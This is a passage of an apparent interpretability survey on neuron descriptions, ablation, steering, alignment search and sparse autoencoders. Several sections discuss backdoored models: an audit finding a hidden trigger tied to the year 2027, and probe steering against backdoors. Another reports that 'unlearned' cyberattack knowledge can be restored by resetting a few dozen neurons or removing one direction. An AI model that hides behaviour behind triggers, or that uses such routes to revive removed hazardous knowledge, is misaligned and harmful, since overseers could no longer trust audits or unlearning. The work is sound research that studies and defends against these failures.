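| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The SAE baselines used latents whose directions were close to the neuron's weights. These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons, so they were at some disadvantage. Even so, more than half of ROTATE's channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test.

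Removing one channel from a neuron's weights could suppress the neuron's response to some inputs but not to others. This is evidence that neurons have parts a researcher can manipulate separately. But a neuron with 50 channels doesn't necessarily have 50 functions. The method masks the tokens it has already used, so it would have to use new ones even if every token belonged to the same concept. A neuron with one main function and some offshoots, as Cammarata describes, could easily produce several channels.

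Combining the channel descriptions also gave better descriptions of whole neurons, which won two to three times as often as the baselines in direct comparisons. This suggests that a single sentence based on a neuron's strongest inputs leaves out a lot.

### Larger models and unfamiliar text

The figure of 2.9 percent from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept that limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

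| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A 2.9 percent limit is also stricter in absolute terms for a larger model because its loss is already lower, so part of the increase may come from the test itself.

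These counts are compatible with the claim that single neurons are interpretable, but they make it less useful for understanding a whole prediction, because even perfect descriptions of 286,000 neurons would be too much to read. Circuits for a narrow task only have to preserve one difference in the output, so they can be much smaller, as Arora and colleagues showed.

inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a "shared" expert that processes every token. Including its neurons raises the proportion kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and then 12 percent are enough to stay within the same limit.

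The router may also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons seemed very selective on the tokens they received. But they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity.

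Another objection is that descriptions depend on the text used to find and test them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the same unit seemed to represent different concepts in different datasets. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of data is especially important for anticipating problems in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on random strings of words, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. Input synthesis goes somewhat beyond ordinary text, but it looks for inputs that fit the description. An auditor would also want to find inputs that strongly activate the neuron but don't fit the description.

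### Whether other directions would do as well

Accurate descriptions of neurons don't by themselves show that the neuron axes are special, because random directions can seem meaningful too. Cammarata's 90 percent figure and the 95 percent detection accuracy are evidence that neurons can be described, but they would favour the neuron axes only if rotated axes scored lower. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but none of their three main results compares neurons with other directions.

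The circuit results provide a better comparison, because SAEs are trained to find directions that give sparse descriptions. Neurons needed about as few units without any extra training, so the neuron axes are at least competitive with one set of learned directions on the tasks tested. The 100-fold advantage over MLP outputs is weaker evidence about the axes, because neuron space and residual space differ in dimension as well as in axes. Comparing the neurons with a random rotation of the same activations would isolate the effect of the axes.

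For the sparsity result, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 activations. If a random rotation made the values approximately Gaussian, the strongest 320 would contain only about 38 percent of the vector's squared length. Discarding the rest would probably raise the model's loss by much more than 2.9 percent. Such a rise would show that the neuron axes are statistically privileged, but not that they are meaningful. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream also stand out statistically, yet some carry almost no information about the input.

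Shone and Dunlap's finding about outputs bears more directly on meaning. If one neuron writes "John" and another writes "Texas", an axis halfway between them writes some of both, so it must do worse on a test that counts unrelated concepts. Rotating a whole layer would mix thousands of output vectors this way, so if most neurons write one concept each, most rotated axes should write a blend. But a blend of thousands might have no recognisable concept, and a count of axes with two concepts would then miss it. The control would therefore have to score how clear each readout is, using the same scoring for neurons and rotated axes.

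## Ablating and steering single neurons

An accurate description of a neuron predicts when it is active, but later layers may not use that activity. To test whether they do, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes the neuron's contribution, and steering raises or lowers it.

### Removing a unit or any other direction

Let h be the vector of a layer's neuron activations and e_i the unit vector along axis i. Setting neuron i to zero gives

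h′ = h − h_i e_i

which subtracts the component of h along one axis. The same formula removes any direction v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If h = (3, 1), ablating the first neuron leaves (0, 1), while removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) leaves (1, −1). A ReLU layer never outputs −1, so removing an off-axis direction can give later layers values they have never received.

Zero isn't always a neutral value either. A more general formula sets the component to some value c:

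h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

Zero ablation uses c = 0, mean ablation uses the average of v·h over a dataset, and resampling uses the value from another input. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on 5 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Zero ablation changes the neuron's value on only 5 percent of inputs, while mean ablation changes it on all of them. This may be why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in an image classifier. Zero ablation was more damaging for the massive activations in Llama-2, because they are large and almost constant.

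Ablating an MLP neuron also differs from removing its output direction from the residual stream. Suppose the neuron adds 2w to the stream, where w is a unit vector, and other parts of the model have already added 3w. Ablating the neuron removes only its 2w, but removing the direction w removes all 5w.

### Spread features and shared units

Ablating one unit removes very little of a feature that is spread evenly over many units. With d units, the feature's direction is u = (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, and a feature of strength s contributes s/√d to each unit. Ablating one unit lowers the readout u·h from s to s(1 − 1/d), a loss of 1 percent when d = 100. Removing the component of h along u would eliminate the feature completely.

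If several features share a unit, ablating it also removes unrelated content. For example, if five independent features with equal variance and perpendicular directions each have a component of 0.4 along the same axis, each supplies a fifth of the variance in that unit's activation. Ablating the unit to study one feature therefore removes variance that is four-fifths due to the other four, while 84 percent of the studied feature's own variance survives, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

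| Result of ablating a unit | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | The model depends on the unit having something like its usual value | A change that is simply very large, an unusual replacement value, or other features that share the unit |
| No effect | The model can do the tested task without this unit | Duplicate units, compensation by later layers, or a feature spread over many units |
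| Effect on one task only | The unit matters more for this task than for the others tested | A task the model could barely do anyway, or too few comparison tasks |

Ablation can understate a neuron's importance because later layers can compensate for its loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which ablating one part of a language model activated later parts that are normally dormant. Suppose a neuron directly adds 2 points to the correct token's score. If later layers respond to its removal by adding 1.4 points, the score falls by only 0.6. If researchers hold the later layers' outputs at their original values, the score falls by the full 2 points. Normalisation causes a milder form of compensation because it scales up whatever remains.

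A large effect from ablating a unit is meaningful only when compared with the effect of removing something else of the same size. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size about 1, except for one coordinate of 8. Its component along a random direction is about 1, so removing that component changes the vector only an eighth as much as ablating the large coordinate. Subtracting a random vector of length 8 makes a change of the same size as the ablation. Another option is to choose random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the unit's axis. If ablating the unit still has a larger effect than these baselines, the size of the change alone can't explain the difference.

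### Selective units in image classifiers

It seems natural to expect that a unit that responds only to cats is especially important to a classifier. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's performance. In convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which applies the same filter at every position in the image.

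Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity correlated only weakly with the damage from ablation (0.095). In a network for small colour photographs the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship.

However, overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to one class. If removing a unit cuts accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes from 80 to 30 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018) therefore measured accuracy on each class separately and found that some units mattered a great deal for particular classes. It also compared the units with an equal number of randomly rotated directions. The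 units' effects were more concentrated on a few classes than the rotated directions' effects, but the units' advantage for overall accuracy was small.

Redundancy is another problem. If two units both detect cats, removing either one may do nothing, while removing both does a lot of damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they ablated single units, but found signs that selectivity helps when they ablated many together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present, so it can't reveal what the network would have learned without it. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training to test whether a network needs selective units.

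Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy faster as more units were removed. These networks were also more sensitive to noise added to all units at once, which perturbs random directions, so their fragility isn't specific to the native axes. The researchers caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as textures, so their results don't show that interpretable units in general are unimportant.

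### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for MLP neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. They kept only neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, to exclude those that depended on one phrasing. This left an average of about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29 percent, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31 percent.

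These effects are causal, but they don't show that the neurons store the fact. The method selects neurons for their influence on the answer, so some effect is expected. A neuron that promotes the names of cities would pass the test for Dublin without storing anything about Ireland.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed this point in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same method to grammar and found neurons for patterns such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, which few people would call a fact about the world. They also found that editing the selected neurons often changed probabilities without changing the model's answer. They argue that MLP weights store complex patterns in text, that these patterns do not amount to knowledge, and that an account of how models recall facts must also include attention.

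More recent results also suggest that a handful of neurons isn't enough to remove a fact. For 15 of the 18 facts Shone and Dunlap tested, removal took between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). These numbers aren't directly comparable with the one for BERT, because lowering a probability is easier than making the answer wrong. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez, apparently because the remaining neurons still steered it towards a famous Latin American author.

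### Steering with a neuron's output

To steer with an MLP neuron, a researcher adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream:

x ← x + αw

This has the same immediate effect as raising the neuron's activation by α.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether existing neurons could replace trained steering vectors. They chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that most activated each one, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this pattern if harmfulness lies partly along a neuron's axis, since a trained classifier can combine many neurons.

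Changing a single neuron can have a large effect on a model's output. The exploratory post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* gave Gemma-2-2B two prompts whose correct completions were Austin and Sacramento. It ranked neurons by the difference in their activation between the prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the relevant scores. Copying the top-ranked neuron's difference into the Austin prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4 percent.

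In another of the post's experiments, steering the top 100 neurons shifted a token's score by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Random neurons are a weak baseline because most neurons' activations probably changed much less between the prompts than the top 100's. The author also permuted the activation differences and reversed their sign, which greatly weakened or reversed the effect. These controls are more informative because they keep the overall size of the intervention the same.

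The effect of steering need not be proportional to its strength. Raising the activation of one neuron in layer 18 of the same model by 0.25 to 2 slightly increased the model's preference for "Austin" over "the". Ablating the neuron reduced that preference, but so did a large increase or decrease in its activation. Someone who had only ablated the neuron might have predicted that larger increases would keep strengthening the preference.

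Very strong pushes can produce striking behaviour that is hard to interpret. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and down and recorded the model's replies to "Who are you?" Each push started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual vector and was reduced if the reply was incoherent. In about 4 percent of replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it call itself a smallpox virus. This doesn't mean that the neuron normally represents smallpox, or even identity. Pushes of the same length along random directions would show how often any strong disturbance produces a strange persona.

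In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours, or backdoors, in 16 models by steering along a direction from a linear probe. The probe's direction worked no better than random ones, which shows why a random-direction baseline matters. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, so a steering method may look more selective than it is.

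### Audits of finetuned and unlearned models

Comparing neurons can also help show what finetuning has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. This method depends on each neuron's role staying roughly intact, and they found that finetuning reuses functions learned in pretraining. The comparison would make little sense between models trained from different seeds, because their neurons don't share an order.

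新智元 describes a blind test with 68 small sets of finetuning changes, of which 58 contained a hidden behaviour. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| The same, plus steering along the largest directions of change from finetuning | 61% |
| All of the above, plus neuron readings | 75% |

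The best estimate of the neurons' contribution is the 14-point gain from 61 to 75 percent, because steering accounts for the rest. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This is good evidence that the readings are useful, but it doesn't show that neuron axes are better than other directions. Testing that would require giving the auditor equally well-labelled readings from rotated axes.

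Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in 23 models that other researchers had trained to remove knowledge about cyberattacks. Some scored close to 25 percent on four-way multiple-choice questions, the score expected from guessing. But when the test instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

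The methods seemed to hide the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal computation, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test worked this way. In other models, including those trained with gradient ascent, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was suppressed near the output. In most of these models, neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and in some, hundreds of times more active.

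Interventions support this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. So few neurons could hardly contain the answers themselves, which suggests that the rest of the network still did. For two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. This direction was defined by the average shift on cybersecurity questions and need not lie along any native axis.

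### Distributed alignment search

If a feature doesn't lie along a native axis, one can look for its direction and intervene there. Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. It begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network uses. For example, a network that compares two pairs of shapes might first compute whether the shapes in the first pair are equal. DAS tests whether some set of directions stores this intermediate result:

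1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activations h_b and h_s at one layer.
2. Rotate both vectors with a matrix R, copy the first k coordinates of the rotated source into the rotated base, and rotate the result back.
3. Finish running the network from this altered vector. Compare its answer with the one the hypothesised algorithm gives when its intermediate result comes from the source.
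4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the answers agree more often, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

When k = 1, the second step is the resampling formula from above, with a learned direction v:

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

Swapping along a direction can find variables that swapping single units misses, such as formality (s) and tone (t) stored at 45 degrees to the axes. Let the base text be informal and positive (s = 0, t = 1) and the source formal and positive (s = t = 1). Their stored vectors are (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). Copying only the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (0, 0.71), which corresponds to s = 0.5 and t = 0.5, so formality changes only halfway and tone wrongly drops by half. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71) instead gives (0, 1.41), which changes formality completely and leaves tone unchanged.

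The usual score is interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). They also found the learned alignments more interpretable than alignments with single units.

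A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the description is complete. The representation of entailment consisted of smaller parts that encoded the identities of the words, whereas the representation of equality could not be divided this way. The number of directions k is also a choice, and *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) learns it as part of the search.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

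Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping values along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. This illusion requires a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the feature. Swapping along the diagonal between them uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

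Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose the input is x = 1, and the component of its hidden vector along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) is replaced with the component from a source input of 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source input exactly, even though the swap didn't change the third unit.

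We can work out which directions pass this test. If w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 2, 1) are the incoming and outgoing weights, swapping along v changes the output by

(v·w₁)(v·w₂) × (source − base)

so any unit vector with (v·w₁)(v·w₂) = 1 passes. Among the three native axes, only the third does. Among all directions, infinitely many do.

The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to attention heads that pass along which of the two names came first, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in that MLP's neuron activations that seemed to carry the order of the names.

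To measure the effect, they computed how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent means no preference for either name:

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All the MLP's neuron activations | −8% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction learned in the residual stream | 140.7% |
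| The same residual direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model. This mismatch is a warning sign, because the whole-layer swap includes everything the layer normally contributes. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot change the layer's output, also eliminated most of the effect. Such parts are easy to find in an MLP. This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 residual coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activation have no effect on its output. The learned residual direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine representation of the order of the names.

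They also connect the illusion to fact editing. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple change to the weights, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that an edit's success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition also classifies some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The copying network lends some support to the first objection, because whether its direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of axes. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate the network's hidden layer so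 that the "illusory" direction becomes the axis that carries the signal and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair.

This argument is harder to make in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. The model computes the two at different points, and the nonlinearity ties the MLP neurons to their own axes. I think the result for the whole layer is still the strongest evidence that the learned MLP direction was misleading, because it doesn't depend on how an illusion is defined.

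DAS solves a problem with single-unit ablation, but it can overfit. Testing single neurons in this layer involves 3,072 candidates, while a search over directions has 3,071 continuous parameters and favors any direction that changes the output correctly. Testing on new inputs exposes directions that fit only the training examples, but not a dormant pathway, which can work just as well on new inputs. Detecting a dormant pathway also requires the whole-layer swap and the removal of the disconnected part.

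## Sparse autoencoders and the axes of a learned dictionary

Distributed alignment search looks for the direction of a concept the researcher has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without a list of concepts. It learns thousands at once, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. These directions can point anywhere, so SAEs largely don't depend on the network's native axes. But each learned direction corresponds to an axis of the SAE's own latent space, and most problems with SAEs concern what those axes mean.

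### The objective and its rotation symmetry

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction. Each entry f_i is the activation of one SAE latent, and column i of W_dec is the direction d_i that this latent contributes. In the classic version, σ is a ReLU and training minimises

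‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active latents, so that few are active on any input. The columns d_i must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to compensate. Newer versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold.

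Now rotate the activations and adjust the SAE to match:

x → Rx  W_enc → W_enc Rᵀ  W_dec → R W_dec  b_dec → R b_dec

Suppose a rotation R maps each activation x to Rx, and we adapt an SAE by replacing W_enc with W_enc Rᵀ and multiplying the decoder weights and bias by R. The encoder then computes W_enc RᵀRx + b_enc, which equals W_enc x + b_enc, so every latent keeps its value. The decoder outputs Rx̂, and the error ‖Rx − Rx̂‖ equals ‖x − x̂‖ because rotation preserves lengths. The sparsity term and the lengths of the decoder columns don't change either. Every SAE for the native activations therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones. The same replacement adapts an existing SAE to a checkpoint rotated with QuaRot, if R is known.

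Preprocessing can break this symmetry. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 60 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 47 percent of the total variance, so an SAE can explain nearly half the variance by reconstructing it alone. If the researcher first rescales every coordinate to unit variance, its share falls to 0.02 percent. But in a basis that spreads the outlier evenly across coordinates, the same rescaling leaves the outlier's direction with about 47 percent of the variance. SAEs trained on the rescaled data from each basis would learn quite different dictionaries.

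Adam also breaks the symmetry, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam, as is usual. A rotation control could show how much this matters by training one SAE on x and another on Rx from matching starting weights, then comparing their latents.

### The axes inside the dictionary

The sparsity penalty acts on one latent at a time, so it depends on the axes of the latent space, just as a penalty on absolute weights makes a linear probe depend on the axes of its input space. The ReLU also acts on each latent separately, so the architecture privileges latents for the same reason it privileges MLP neurons. This doesn't guarantee that each latent or neuron stands for a concept.

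Researchers who interpret latents one at a time have to assume that each concept lies along a single direction, is absent from most inputs, and has its own latent in the encoding that minimizes the training loss. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

### Splitting, composition and absorption

A latent in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, a latent for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) became three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

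Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes to find out whether larger dictionaries only add detail. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstructions, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Some latents did, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. One of them, for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. When the phrase occurred, that SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

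The L1 penalty causes a different problem in large dictionaries. Suppose "blue" and "square" lie along perpendicular directions and a blue square activates both with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the vector with an L1 penalty of 2, while a single "blue square" latent along the diagonal reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE can therefore achieve a lower penalty with nine combined latents than with six basic ones, even if colour and shape are independent.

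Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are combinations of simpler parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. This is good evidence that many latents are combinations, but it is incomplete because the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and its own latents may not be atomic.

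Absorption has the same cause. Every occurrence of "lion" starts with L, so an SAE can reduce the penalty by building "starts with L" into its "lion" latent. The latent for the letter then responds to words that start with L, except "lion". Someone who read only the examples that activate it most strongly would have no reason to suspect an exception.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured this using a task where the right answer is always known: identifying a word's first letter. Latents that seemed to track a letter varied widely in precision and recall. None of the SAEs matched a linear probe on the same activations, so the activations encoded the letter along a direction that no single latent captured. Tuning the SAEs reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

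Some researchers have responded by building the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns latents in a tree structure and reuses the first-letter task to measure splitting. It counts a letter as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Leask and colleagues conclude more modestly that SAEs may be useful even if their latents aren't canonical, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

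### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn many different latents, which is evidence against treating latents as the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 percent of the 32,768 latents were shared. In an SAE for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 percent.

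Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others. The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. Any single training run therefore probably misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

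In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer a partial defence of SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters.

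They also found that the unstable latents from different seeds lie in roughly the same subspace. If several features share a plane with no preferred axes, each SAE can divide that plane differently. A synthetic test supports this account. Of 100 known features, 80 had generic directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In this case, seed dependence comes from arbitrary axes in one part of the dictionary.

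The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the synthetic test because the shared subspace is large. The unstable latents have an effective dimension about 60 percent that of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would already contain about 60 percent of any vector's squared length. It is more telling that the leading directions from one seed also accurately described the unstable latents of other seeds.

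Stability depends strongly on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The SAEs in the first two rows explain about the same amount of variance, but the more stable one needs nearly three times as many active latents. Longer training doesn't eliminate the instability either, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

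Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling latents from many runs and keeping those that recurred most often. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead changes how each SAE is trained, and checks the result with pairing criteria like those of Paulo and Belrose. But stability can't show that latents are atomic. If blue squares are common in the data, training favors a "blue square" latent regardless of the seed.

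### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may not fit on one axis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that can't be reduced to separate directions. It found that the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

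Circular features are difficult to handle with single latents because a position on a circle requires two coordinates. Suppose seven latents point to the days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. Adding Tuesday's direction at full strength to Monday's vector gives a vector of length 1.8 that points halfway between the two days. To reach Tuesday, a researcher must also remove Monday's contribution, which means changing two latents together.

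Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the general case of a manifold, a curved low-dimensional shape such as a circle or a sphere, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An SAE could capture a circle with a small fixed group of latents that span its plane, or it could tile the circle, with each latent responding to only one stretch. The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, where many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches. They call this dilution. Among the latents that represented calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

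On this account, seed dependence is unsurprising, because a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that many negative results about SAEs come from interpreting latents one at a time, since a group of latents can preserve a shape that no single latent shows.

To find groups of latents that together represent a manifold, without using labels, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling J_ij, which is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active and for their links to other latents. Latents that cover different parts of the same curve often exclude each other, so strong couplings of either sign can mark a group. Earlier work had used the similarity of decoder directions,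 but this didn't separate the groups clearly. The Ising method recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues regard it as a workaround until there is a method designed to find manifolds directly.

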